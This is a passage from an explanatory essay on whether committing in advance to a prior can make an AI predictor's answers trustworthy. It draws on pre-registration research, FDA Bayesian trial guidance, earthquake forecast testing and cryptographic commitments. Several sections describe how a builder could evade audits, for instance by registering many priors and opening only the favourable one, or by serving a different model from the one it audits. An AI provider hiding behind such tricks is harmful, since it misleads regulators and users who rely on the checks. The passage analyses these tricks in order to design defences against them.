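Registration alone made no visible difference, but trials with a plan looked better than registered trials without one. In the caliper test, the share of borderline results that reached significance was 7 to 15 percentage points lower with a plan, depending on the specification, and four of the five estimates were statistically significant. But Brodeur and colleagues found no difference at the looser 10% threshold.

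A footnote in the paper makes it less clear that plans prevent p-hacking. On the caliper test, trials with a plan did better than registered trials without one, but no better than unregistered trials. Registered trials without a plan also show more publication bias than unregistered trials, and it is hard to see how registering could cause that. Some of the pattern may arise because careful researchers attach plans while less careful ones register the minimum to get the credential. Brodeur and colleagues mention selection as a possible explanation of the footnote's result, and suggest that future work look at whether researchers use registration without a plan strategically.

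A registry entry might also do little for more mundane reasons. Only 29 of the 83 registrations came before the trial started, and most came while it was already running. Many entries were vague, listing "health outcomes" instead of something specific like "incidence of cardiac arrest". About a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention, and eight articles contained no registered outcomes.

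Brodeur and colleagues also coded each entry as vague or specific, but found no clear link between specific wording and less p-hacking. The case for detail rests mostly on their comparison of studies with and without a plan, which they label exploratory because it wasn't in their own plan.

Economists' randomised trials also had little p-hacking to remove. In earlier work, the publication advantage was 4.72 for studies that use instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects without an experiment, so a plan might remove more p-hacking in those studies.

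### When the journal decides before the results

Registered reports show the largest difference in this literature. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% figure is implausibly high. Researchers often aim for a sample large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time, so even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, studies of that size would support only about 80% of them. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the gap is plausibly due in part to less publication bias and fewer false positives in registered reports. Researchers may also use registered reports for riskier hypotheses, since they know the journal will publish the result even if the hypothesis isn't supported.

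Ordinary pre-registration in psychology shows no comparable effect. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) matched 193 studies that had won a badge or prize for pre-registration with 193 similar unregistered studies. Just under 70% of the results were positive in both groups, and effect sizes didn't differ significantly either. The registered studies had larger samples, averaging 960 participants against 537. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size made no difference.

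The two studies counted results differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast is consistent with how the two formats constrain journals and authors. When a paper only has a preregistration badge, the journal can still prefer a positive result, and the author can still hope that nobody reads the plan. Reviewers of a registered report know the plan, and its author gains much less from a positive result.

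A newer study found a small difference for ordinary pre-registration. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 articles from 19 sports science journals, of which 201 reported a pre-registration. Among articles with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of the registered studies and 57% of the others. But of the 134 registered studies that stated a hypothesis, 93 had registrations with no hypothesis or a different one from the published paper.

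### Papers that depart from their plans

Other fields have similar problems. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked all 27 studies that *Psychological Science* published with a pre-registration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Two followed their plans completely. Of the rest, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* describes an examination of 459 studies, more than half of which had dropped or added hypotheses. In political science, Plümper's *Do Political Scientists Stick to Their Pre-Registration Plans?* found that most of the registered studies in its sample added, omitted or substantially rewrote hypotheses.

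Neuroscientists who record brain activity with electrodes on the scalp make many choices when processing the signal, so a plan should be especially useful to them. The psychologist Peter Clayson and his team found 385 registered studies of this kind, 92 of which had led to published papers. Fifteen of the 92 kept fully to their plans, and on average the papers matched about 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson told The Transmitter that this doesn't imply fraud. Busy researchers probably don't bother to report small changes they expect to make no difference.

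*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues) compared 300 studies with their plans and found that researchers mostly kept to their definitions of variables. They departed more often from their data collection procedures, statistical models and rules for excluding data. Plans didn't get better over the years, but researchers who used a more comprehensive template wrote plans that others could follow more easily. Deviations are also common in meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco, 2025) found a median of eight undisclosed deviations in pre-registered ones.

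Departing from a plan is often the right thing to do. Bennett and colleagues had planned to cross-check only 10% of their data, but found 96% agreement, decided this wasn't good enough and checked everything. They listed this change and several others in the paper, so readers can judge whether any of them helped the result. An undisclosed change misleads readers about how the analysis came about. Some philosophers of science think disclosure may not be enough. Rubin (2024) argues in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* that once researchers may deviate, pre-registration doesn't help readers judge how severely a study tested its hypothesis.

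A researcher can also follow a plan exactly and still p-hack, if the plan is written only in prose. *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking* (Röseler, 2025) shows that this is possible even with a simple correlation unless the registration includes the analysis code. Suppose a researcher plans to correlate exercise with sleep, but doesn't specify which of two correlation coefficients to use, whether to drop outliers, or whether to fill in missing answers. Those three choices allow eight analyses, all consistent with the plan.

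### Who opens the plan?

Few peer reviewers look for these problems, although they seem well placed to catch them. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* covers 201 articles from the PLOS journals, which publish their reviews. An editor or reviewer mentioned the pre-registration for 43% of the articles, opened it for 14% and commented on how it related to the manuscript for 10%. Of the 689 editors and reviewers, 3% made such a comment. These are minimums, since a reviewer could read a plan without mentioning it.

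Showing reviewers a trial's registered primary outcome doesn't seem to be enough to make the published outcome match it. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, Jones, Adams and colleagues tested this at 13 medical journals, which started sending reviewers a sheet with the registered outcome at different times, in random order. Published outcomes matched registered ones in 38% of accepted papers before the change and 40% after it. The study included 173 accepted papers, so it could have missed a moderate improvement, but the sheet clearly didn't solve the problem. Two other journals assigned reviewers specifically to look for undisclosed discrepancies in 21 manuscripts, and authors addressed most of the reviewers' comments. This pilot had no comparison group, so it mainly shows that such checks are feasible.

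Readers can still use a public plan to check a paper after publication. The blog post *It's Ariely time* (2024) discusses a psychology paper whose abstract called its study "pre-registered" although the reported analyses didn't match the plan. The journal had published it anyway, but outside readers could see the mismatch because the plan was online.

The best-known case concerns *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, which John Protzko and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023. Several laboratories had tried to repeat one another's new findings and succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. Protzko and colleagues credited practices such as pre-registration and large samples. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes these practices and runs a large registry, announced the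 paper under the title *The reforms are working*.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then compared the paper with the project's records. The project was originally meant to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists investigate them. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they reported that replicability was not the planned outcome, and that the replicability analyses had not been pre-registered, although the paper claimed they had.

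The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months, according to Jessica Hullman's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the retraction notice, whose reasons include the missing pre-registration and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

The laboratories may well have repeated one another's findings at a high rate, but the paper no longer supports the claim that rigorous methods were responsible. The case is worrying for anyone relying on public commitments, because a false statement about pre-registration passed review at a leading journal, in a paper partly about pre-registration. It went uncorrected until two outsiders took the time to read the records.

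### Would careful researchers have done well anyway?

None of the comparisons between registered and unregistered studies randomly assigned researchers to register. If researchers who write detailed plans would have reported honestly without them, the comparisons overstate what plans achieve. This is a serious problem for the favourable results (the 1.38 for economists with a plan and the 44% for registered reports) but less of one for the null results. If conscientious researchers are more likely to earn badges, their studies should have shown less p-hacking than the matched ones even if the badge did nothing, and they didn't.

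One way to avoid the selection problem is to study what happens when registration becomes compulsory. Brodeur and colleagues cite two such studies from medicine. Tamar Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias, the tendency of a drug trial to favour the company that paid for it. But Albert Fang and Macartan Humphreys compared p-values in medical journals before and after a registration requirement and found no change near the significance thresholds. Oostrom's result is more relevant to a company that wants its own drug approved, and it is one of the more encouraging findings for early commitment.

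The American Economic Association's journals have required registration for field experiments since January 2018, yet only 35% of the test statistics from randomised trials in those journals come from articles that meet Brodeur and colleagues' definition of pre-registered. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between plans and credibility might not hold under a mandate, since people who write plans because they have to may write worse ones.

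### What carries over to a predictor's prior

A vague commitment to a prior would constrain the builder little more than no commitment at all. If the public entry promises "a broad prior that favours simple explanations", all eight priors in the earlier illustration might fit, and a builder who picks among them after each query would keep the full gain of 0.71 in log-odds. An entry that narrows the field to two priors still leaves a gain of 0.28, enough to raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.57. The gain disappears only when the entry specifies a single prior, so the builder has to deposit the file itself and the code that runs it, much as Röseler recommends for correlations.

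To the extent that registered reports have worked, they suggest two further additions. Outsiders would review the prior before the builder commits to it, and the builder would agree in advance to release the answers, whatever they are. Maziarz (2026) argues in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that ordinary pre-registration leaves the incentives of science unchanged. Similarly, a builder who wants lenient answers about drugs will still want them after publishing a prior.

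A predictor should be easier to check than a psychology paper. A reviewer has to read the plan and the paper and judge whether the paper followed the plan, whereas a computer can rerun the committed files and compare two numbers. But somebody still has to run the check, and the record of peer review suggests that this won't happen by itself. If outsiders check one answer in ten, about the rate at which anyone at the PLOS journals commented on how a paper related to its plan, a builder who secretly swaps in a different prior goes undetected nine times out of ten. The swap then benefits the builder on average unless the loss from getting caught is more than nine times the gain from the swap.

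## Who already fixes priors or forecasting code in advance?

Clinical trials and earthquake forecasting already have institutions that check priors or forecasts fixed in advance. Companies that plan a Bayesian clinical trial agree on the prior with a regulator before they see the results. Seismologists submit their forecasts, or the programs that produce them, to a testing centre that scores them against later earthquakes. Both practices are closer to pre-registering an AI predictor than ordinary study registration is, because they fix a prior or a working forecaster in advance. Machine learning also has a protocol for registering predictive models, though so far it relies on researchers' honesty.

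### How a drug regulator examines a prior

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices since 2010. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) covers drugs and products such as vaccines. FDA published it as a draft in January, and it was still a draft in June, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026). Such guidance is not legally binding, but a company that uses a different approach must still comply with the underlying law.

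Under the draft, a company should write the full prior into the trial protocol, justify it, and send it to FDA early enough to get comments before the trial starts. Most of the advice concerns *informative* priors, which "borrow" results from earlier trials. For these, FDA wants the company to set its rules for choosing sources before it searches for any, and to list each source it left out and why. The company also has to consider evidence that the drug doesn't work. The draft adds that it can help if the company settles the borrowing method before seeing the results of the trials it will borrow from. This resembles the strict version of the predictor scheme, in which the builder commits to a prior before anyone assembles the dataset.

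In the device guidance, FDA warns that including only favourable studies creates bias. It also says priors based on expert opinion may be problematic, because an approval could stall if FDA advisory panel members don't share the opinion. FDA advises companies to meet with it beforehand and agree on what prior information they will use and how.

The company also declares in advance what will count as success, usually in the form

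$$P(d > a \mid \text{data}) > c$$

where $d$ is the drug's effect, $a$ is the smallest effect that matters and $c$ is the required posterior probability. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, a statistician's reading of the draft, counts this explicit criterion among FDA's main demands, alongside a well-argued prior and advance evidence of how the design will perform.

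### What a borrowed prior does to the error rate

An example with invented numbers shows why FDA wants that evidence. Suppose an earlier trial put a drug's benefit at two standard errors above zero, and the company plans a new trial of the same size. It uses a *power prior*, which counts each earlier patient as a fraction $w$ of a new one. If the new trial's result is $z$ standard errors above zero, the combined result is

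$$\frac{z + 2w}{\sqrt{1 + w}}$$

and the company succeeds if this exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to a posterior probability of 0.975 that the drug has some benefit.

| Weight $w$ on each earlier patient | Result needed in the new trial | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a drug as good as the earlier estimate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 2.5% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 8% | 73% |
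| 1 | 0.77 | 22% | 89% |

Borrowing makes it much easier to recognise a good drug, but a useless drug whose first trial was lucky passes nearly nine times as often. Even a commitment to $w = 1$ made years ahead would not change the 22%. This is why the FDA often expects *discounting*, meaning a weight below 1 or another way of widening the prior. In a trial on children, for instance, undiscounted adult results might already meet the success criterion, so the children's results would often make no difference.

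Real trial designs are usually too complex to calculate error rates with a formula, so companies simulate thousands of trials with a known true effect, run the planned analysis on each and count how many succeed. In its device guidance, FDA asks for error rates calculated this way. It may then ask the company to discount the borrowed data more, or accept a higher false-positive rate if it trusts that data.

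FDA's 2026 draft puts less weight on the false-positive rate when a prior uses outside information. FDA argues that it is inconsistent to assume a benefit in the prior and then judge that prior by how it performs when there is no benefit. If FDA and the company agree not to cap the false-positive rate, the company can report other figures, such as how often a declared success would be real. It calculates these by simulating trials in which the drug's true effect is drawn from a "design prior". The company should use several design priors, including pessimistic ones, and they can differ from the prior used in the final analysis.

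Simulation provides part of what was missing when Kasy and Spiess's theory was applied to priors. A regulator can check whether a proposed test stays within a limit on false positives without trusting the company's opinions. Simulation lets it check a prior in a similar way, by running the whole analysis on imaginary drugs it chooses. An AI predictor's builder could likewise let outsiders test the system on invented cases with known answers before the commitment. Covering the range of possible cases would be harder than in a drug trial, because a predictor has an open-ended list of questions rather than one.

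FDA also asks for the prior's *effective sample size*, the number of patients whose data would be as informative as the prior. The final report should include the code, software version and random seeds, and show how the conclusions change under other reasonable priors. Readers therefore see a range of answers as well as the committed one, which addresses the earlier worry that a single committed prior hides how arbitrary its answer may be.

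### A trial that passed with borrowed data

Rebyota is an enema made from donated stool, intended to stop the gut infection *Clostridioides difficile* from coming back. Its developer, Rebiotix, had planned two large placebo-controlled trials but struggled to recruit patients, because they could get unapproved stool transplants without risking a placebo. The FDA suggested borrowing data from an earlier, smaller trial instead. *Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3* (Khanna, Assi and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

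The trial's statistical supplement, Khanna, Assi and colleagues (2022), in *RBX2660 for the Prevention of Recurrent Clostridioides difficile Infection*, describes a model in which each trial $s$ has its own placebo success rate and its own treatment effect. In log-odds,

$$\text{placebo}_s = \gamma_s, \qquad \text{Rebyota}_s = \gamma_s + \theta_s$$

The prior links the two trials' effects, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, through a shared distribution. It starts from an expected effect of about zero, and the data help determine how far apart the two effects are. The new trial borrows heavily from the old one if their results agree and less if they disagree, which statisticians call *dynamic borrowing*. The company commits to a rule that uses the data to set how much to borrow.

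| | Success with placebo | Success with Rebyota | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial | 19 of 43 (44%) | 25 of 39 (64%) | 20 points |
| New trial | 53 of 85 (62%) | 126 of 177 (71%) | 9 points |
| Model's estimate for the new trial | 57.5% | 70.6% | 13 points |

The posterior probability that Rebyota beat placebo was 0.991. Under the plan, a result above about 0.975 would count as one successful trial, and a result above about 0.9993 would be persuasive enough to stand in for two. Rebyota met only the lower threshold, and the FDA approved it later in 2022.

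The prior that the company and FDA had agreed on, which borrowed data from the earlier trial, seems to have made the difference between failure and success. A rough calculation from the published counts, with a flat prior and no borrowing, gives a posterior probability of about 0.92 for the new trial alone, below both thresholds. Merging all the patients as if they had been in one trial gives about 0.994, still below the higher one. Borrowing may well have been reasonable, since the earlier trial was real evidence about the same product. But the result can still depend heavily on the agreed prior, however early the parties write it down.

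The trial had also begun before the company fixed its prior. The company added the borrowing model to its analysis plan while the trial was enrolling patients, when it already knew the earlier trial's results. Nobody had yet unblinded the new data, which protected the choice. A committee independent of the company then ran the final analysis.

The committed plan also contained a mistake. In a briefing document for its advisers, FDA (2022) explains that the company had based the plan on preliminary data from the earlier trial, which wrongly left out six patients who never received a dose. The company still reported the planned analysis as its main result, and added a second analysis with corrected data. During its review, FDA asked for a third analysis that defined patient groups the same way in both trials. This raised the posterior probability from 0.986 to 0.991.

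The regulator itself changed the borrowed data after the results were in. Early commitment should make such a change suspicious, but this one did little harm because the reason was public, Khanna and colleagues published both figures, and every version led to the same conclusion.

Some late changes don't need such an excuse. The company adjusted its lower threshold at the end from 0.97706 to 0.97503, using a rule that depended on how many patients the interim analyses had covered, not on their outcomes. A predictor's manifest could also include a rule for later adjustments, as long as the rule takes no input from the query that somebody wants to influence.

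### When the two sides want different priors

The FDA's process assumes that the company and the regulator can agree. Sewell (2023), in *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets*, considers a manufacturer and a regulator with opposing interests and proposes a policy called "Let the data decide". Sewell argues that the policy produces good results under many conditions and gives both sides a reason to agree on a prior.

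A *mixture prior*, one of the discounting methods in FDA's draft, uses data to settle such a dispute. Suppose the company's prior is that 90% of patients will recover, the regulator's is that 50% will, and each gets half the weight. If five of the first ten patients recover, that outcome is about 165 times as likely under the regulator's prior, and the weight on the company's prior drops from 0.5 to 0.006. A company that exaggerates its prior therefore loses influence over the result when there are enough data to expose the exaggeration.

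With a single yes-or-no question and little evidence, a mixture creates the opposite incentive, and each side gains by exaggerating its prior. In the liver example, if the company's prior for damage is 0.2 and the regulator's is 0.8, the average is 0.5, and the high blood test raises it to 0.75. If the company claimed a prior of 0.01 instead, the average would be about 0.4, and the test would raise it to only 0.67. Many of a predictor's queries will be more like this than like a trial with hundreds of patients.

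Sewell also thinks regulators should stop requiring caps on false positives, and gives an example in which a Bayesian analysis adjusted to meet such a cap needs over 300 times as much data as an unadjusted one. That is a serious drawback, but the argument is weaker when the party proposing the prior also profits from approval. The regulator then has good reason to want to know that a prior would pass 22% of useless drugs.

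### Earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have gone further in one respect, by giving the forecaster itself to someone else. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models working group organised an early test in California. It divided the state and its surroundings into 7,682 cells, and research groups submitted the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more that they expected in each cell from the start of 2006 to the end of 2010. Nine of the forecasts were complete. The working group had settled the scoring method and the source of earthquake data beforehand. The basic score was a log-likelihood,

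$$L = \sum_i \left( n_i \ln \lambda_i - \lambda_i - \ln n_i! \right)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the number of earthquakes expected in cell $i$ and $n_i$ is the number that occurred. A forecast gains from high expectations in the cells where earthquakes happen, and pays for each earthquake it expects anywhere.

Thirty-one earthquakes qualified, in 22 cells. A forecast based on the smoothed locations of past earthquakes, including very small ones, did best. But 17 of the 31 were the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of April 2010 and others associated with it. The scoring rule treats earthquakes as independent, but real ones cluster, so one sequence of aftershocks could make a sound forecast appear to have got the total wrong. The organisers had committed to this flawed rule in advance, along with the forecasts.

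The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability took over from the Californian test in 2007 and set up testing centres in several countries, which have since evaluated hundreds of models. Because many of these models issue a new forecast every day, researchers submit their code rather than a table of forecasts made years ahead. A testing centre installs the code, feeds it the latest earthquake data and records the forecast, so the researchers can't adjust the model after a large earthquake.

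Earthquake forecast testing centres are the closest working precedent for fixing an AI predictor in advance. The forecasts change as evidence comes in, but the program that produces them stays the same, and the centre that runs it has no stake in any one model. Seismic networks revise their records, so the centre also has to save the data each forecast used, or nobody can reproduce the forecast later. Whoever runs an AI predictor would have to store the context of each query for the same reason.

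### Declaring a predictive model in two phases

Machine-learning researchers usually work with an existing dataset and set part of it aside as a test set. They can look at the test results, adjust the model and test it again on the same data, which seismologists can't do when forecasting next year's earthquakes. The two-phase form from Hofman and colleagues is meant to prevent some of these adjustments by having researchers define the problem before training and describe the finished model before testing. In the second phase, researchers also report whether anyone has already used the test data, and they can note changes to their first set of answers.

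An example from social media shows why the problem definition has to come first. Researchers wanted to predict how often people would share a post, using information about whoever wrote it. With the same data, a model could be almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post would get at least ten shares, but a model predicting the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation (an $R^2$ of 0.35). Very few posts reach ten shares, so a model can score well on the yes-or-no question by nearly always answering no. If one post in a hundred got that far, a program that always answered no would be 99% accurate without identifying any of the posts that did.

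A predictor's builder could commit to an honest prior and still use the same trick, by choosing afterwards which kind of accuracy to advertise. The manifest should therefore also name the measure of success and the queries it covers.

Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six doctoral students, using practice data with shuffled outcomes. The students could study each variable but couldn't learn which ones were related to depression. Five saw clear value in the procedure. But when asked what they would do if the test score disappointed them, three students described steps that involved going back to the test data, which would spoil the estimate unless they reported it. One student pointed out that a motivated researcher could register a plan and depart from it unnoticed. Another suggested automatic, time-stamped logs of data preparation and training.

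Six short interviews are too few to show how well the form works in practice, but those two students identified its main weakness, which is that the researcher keeps the data, runs the model and reports the score. A seismologist leaves all three to others. Machine learning has also used stronger arrangements than the form. In some prediction contests the organiser keeps the test answers secret, and workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 used registered reports.

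### Queries that nobody can score

The precedents differ in who controls the process and in how long everyone has to wait for a result.

| | What is fixed | Who holds a copy | Who scores it | When outcomes arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebyota trial | Prior, model, success thresholds | The company and FDA | An independent committee, then FDA | Eight weeks per patient, about three years in all |
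| Earthquake tests | Forecasts or code, scoring rule | The organisers or a testing centre | The same body | From a day to five years |
| Hofman and colleagues' form | Problem definition, then the model | A public registry | The researchers | At once, from existing data |

In each of these cases, the outcome is eventually observed. Hofman and colleagues expect pre-registration to help most where truly new data are hard to get, because mistakes in a model that is used daily will show up sooner or later anyway. By that reasoning, commitment matters most for queries whose answers nobody ever observes, and a predictor like the Scientist AI would get many such queries.

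Some of these answers are too dangerous to check. For instance, nobody should carry out the procedure in LawZero's toxin example to see whether 55% was about right. Other answers concern events that didn't happen. The guardrail compares the risk of harm if an answer is released with the risk if it isn't, but only one of those happens. Questions about the distant future are answered too late for anyone who has to decide now whether to trust the predictor.

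Decisions based on the predictor can also determine which outcomes become visible. Suppose a regulator blocks any drug to which the predictor gives more than a 50% probability of causing liver damage. Out of 100 drugs, the predictor gives 60 a probability of 20% and the other 40 a probability of 80%. Twelve of the 60 approved drugs turn out to damage the liver, so the predictor looks perfectly calibrated. If only 16 of the 40 blocked drugs would have done so, the predicted probability for them was twice as high as it should have been, but nobody will find out because patients never take those drugs. If the prior is too lenient, the error eventually shows up, but only after patients have taken the drugs.

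Even when outcomes do arrive, a scorer needs many of them to detect a modest lean. In the earlier illustration, a builder who exploited a shared lean could raise an even chance to 0.62 on every query. At the usual 5% significance level, a scorer would need about 130 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting this. The Californian test produced 31 earthquakes in five years, and they were far from independent.

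One response is to score the predictor on queries that resolve and assume it is equally good on the rest. That assumption is fairly safe for accidental errors that affect all kinds of queries alike, but much less safe against a builder who can tell which queries will resolve and can choose a prior that does well on those and biases the predictions on the others.

If a query never resolves, an outsider with a copy of the predictor can still rerun it and confirm that the answer came from the committed prior, but nobody can test that prior against the outcome. The argument over whether the prior is reasonable then has to happen before the commitment, as it does between a drug company and the FDA, and no later result will show which side was right.

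## How does a cryptographic commitment show which predictor gave an answer?

To check that an answer came from the committed predictor, an outsider has to confirm two things. The first is that the files the builder hands over are the same ones it committed to, which is easy and takes little computation. The second is that those files produced the answer, which is much harder to confirm for a large neural network.

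### Fixing a file without showing it

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The value for the three letters "abc" begins with ba7816bf. Changing one letter gives a completely different value. Different files can share a value, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. Finding them by trying files at random would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, or ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

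A builder can publish a hash of the file containing its prior and keep the file private. When it later releases the file, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash. Cryptographers want such a commitment to be *binding*, meaning the builder can't produce a different file that matches the published hash, and *hiding*, meaning nobody can learn about the file from the hash.

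A plain hash is binding but often not hiding. Suppose everyone knows that the builder chose one of the eight priors in the earlier illustration, and all eight files are public. Anyone can hash all eight files in well under a second and see which hash matches the published one.

The builder can prevent this with a *salt*, a long random number that it hashes together with the file:

$$c = H(\text{salt} \,\|\, \text{file})$$

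Here $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ means that one string follows the other, and $c$ is the value the builder publishes. With a 256-bit salt, someone testing the eight priors has to try each one with $2^{256}$ possible salts. To open the commitment, the builder reveals the salt and the file. The builder has to keep the salt secret until then, unlike a website, which stores its password salts next to the hashes. Each commitment also needs a new salt, since opening one would otherwise reveal the salt for the others.

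A *Merkle tree* lets the builder show some of a predictor's files without showing the others. The builder hashes each file with its own salt, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value is left. The builder publishes only this value, called the root. To prove that one file out of a million belongs to the tree, the builder reveals the file, its salt and about 20 intermediate hashes. A regulator could then see the guardrail threshold without seeing the model's weights. Without a salt, anyone could guess the threshold from its hash, because a number between 0 and 1 with two decimals has only 101 possible values.

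### The protocol, step by step

For the liver predictor, the whole procedure might go like this:

1. The builder writes the manifest. Besides the files and settings described earlier, it lists the software versions and the type of chip, because these can change the answer slightly.
2. It salts and hashes everything in the manifest, down to a single root.
3. It posts the root in a dated public log.
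4. The drug company or the regulator asks about the drug. With each answer, the builder signs a receipt that contains the query, the context, the answer, the time and the number of the log entry.
5. When somebody disputes the answer, the builder opens the commitment, either to everyone or only to an auditor.
6. The checker recomputes the root, compares it with the log, and then tests whether the committed files give the answer on the receipt.

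The log has to be *append-only*, meaning its operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones. One way to do this is to put a hash of the whole log so far into each new entry. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, and people who saved a recent hash will notice. Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind to catch wrongly issued website certificates. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so independent observers need to compare their copies. Hall's proposal for AI judges uses a blockchain for the same purpose.

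A date in the log shows that the manifest existed by then, but not when the builder wrote it. That is enough if the query came later.

The receipt protects both the user and the builder. Without it, the builder could deny having given an answer, or the user could add a critical report to the context afterwards and complain that the rerun disagrees with the original.

### Committing to everything and opening one

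The protocol as it stands has a serious fault, because the builder can post eight commitments, one for each prior, before any query arrives. After seeing the query, it can open whichever commitment gives the answer it wants. The file matches the hash and the date is early enough, so the check succeeds, and the builder gains the same 0.71 in log-odds as if it had chosen its prior after seeing the query. Dishonest stock tipsters use a similar trick when they send different predictions to different people and later advertise the one that came true.

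Salts make this fault harder to spot, because an outsider who sees eight random-looking values in a log can't tell that they are rival versions of one predictor, or even that they come from the same builder.

A hash carries no information about which other hashes exist, so an institution has to accept only one registered entry per predictor and period. For example, the log could hold exactly one entry for the liver predictor for the first quarter, and every answer from that quarter would have to match it. If the builder refused to open the entry, users would treat the answer as failing the check.

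The rule must specify which predictor and which registered prior apply to each query. Otherwise, a builder could register eight predictors under eight names and decide after the query which one to credit with the answer. The user should therefore name the predictor when asking, and the receipt should include that name. A builder could also delay an awkward query until the next quarter and register a prior to suit it, so the answer must use the prior in force when the query arrives. Shorter registration periods let builders correct mistakes sooner, but also give dishonest builders more chances to choose a convenient prior. No existing log appears to enforce such a rule for AI predictors.

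### Could someone break the hash?

Cryptographers have had to retire hash functions. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash value under SHA-1, an older function. To exploit that kind of weakness, a builder would have to prepare both files before committing, because it is far harder to find a second file that matches a value already in the log. Old commitments therefore tend to stay safe for some time after a function starts to fail, which gives a builder time to post new ones under a better function.

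AI has recently made this worry more pressing. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name any algorithm or mention hash functions or proofs about AI models. They said the findings don't weaken the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

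A week earlier, Cook (2026) wrote in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that few people expect a mathematical breakthrough to threaten functions like SHA-256, because these functions have so little mathematical structure to exploit. Ben-Sasson (2026) argues in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that hash-based methods have fewer patterns for an AI to find. He co-invented the STARK proof system and runs the company StarkWare, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his argument agrees with Cook's.

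The signatures on the receipts may be more vulnerable. Many systems use 256-bit elliptic curves for digital signatures. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from a US National Security Agency (NSA) advisory issued on 2 December that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. If so, somebody might be able to forge a receipt for an answer the builder never gave.

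That is still an inference. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA recommends only a few algorithms, so its request that people look out for others doesn't mean the others are insecure. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that officials haven't said which algorithms are affected, so the public has had to rely on hints from people who may or may not know. A builder starting now can avoid the question by signing receipts with ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard that Valsorda considers sound.

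### From the file to the answer

Opening the commitment proves that the builder still has the registered file, but not that the builder used it to answer the query. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions *fairwashing*, in which a provider serves a biased model to its users and swaps in an unbiased one for the audit. A builder could similarly answer queries with unregistered priors and present the registered ones for the audit.

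There are several ways to tie an answer to the committed files, and they require trust in different people and things.

| Method | What a successful check shows | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone reruns the published files | The answer is the committed predictor's, to within rounding | Their own computer |
| An auditor reruns the files in confidence | The same | The auditor |
| A secure chip signs the answer | A chip loaded with the committed files gave the answer | The chip's maker, and that nobody has extracted its key |
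| The builder supplies a zero-knowledge proof | Weights that match the committed hash give this answer | The proof system and the software that implements it |
| The builder records each computation, and a checker audits the record | The builder ran the stated model, exactly or approximately, depending on the scheme | The audit protocol, and whoever does the checking |

The simplest way to check which predictor gave an answer is to rerun the published files. This requires running the predictor once more on a machine large enough to hold it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is too much for a home computer but manageable for a regulator or a university.

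### Why an honest rerun can disagree

Running the same files twice on the same query can give slightly different answers. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

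The processors that run neural networks split long sums into pieces and work on them in parallel. The order in which they combine the pieces can depend on the chip, the software version and how many other queries they are handling. Fixing the random seeds doesn't remove this variation, because it doesn't come from random numbers.

A checker therefore has to accept any answer within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the rerun:

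$$|\ell_{\text{reported}} - \ell_{\text{rerun}}| \le \varepsilon$$

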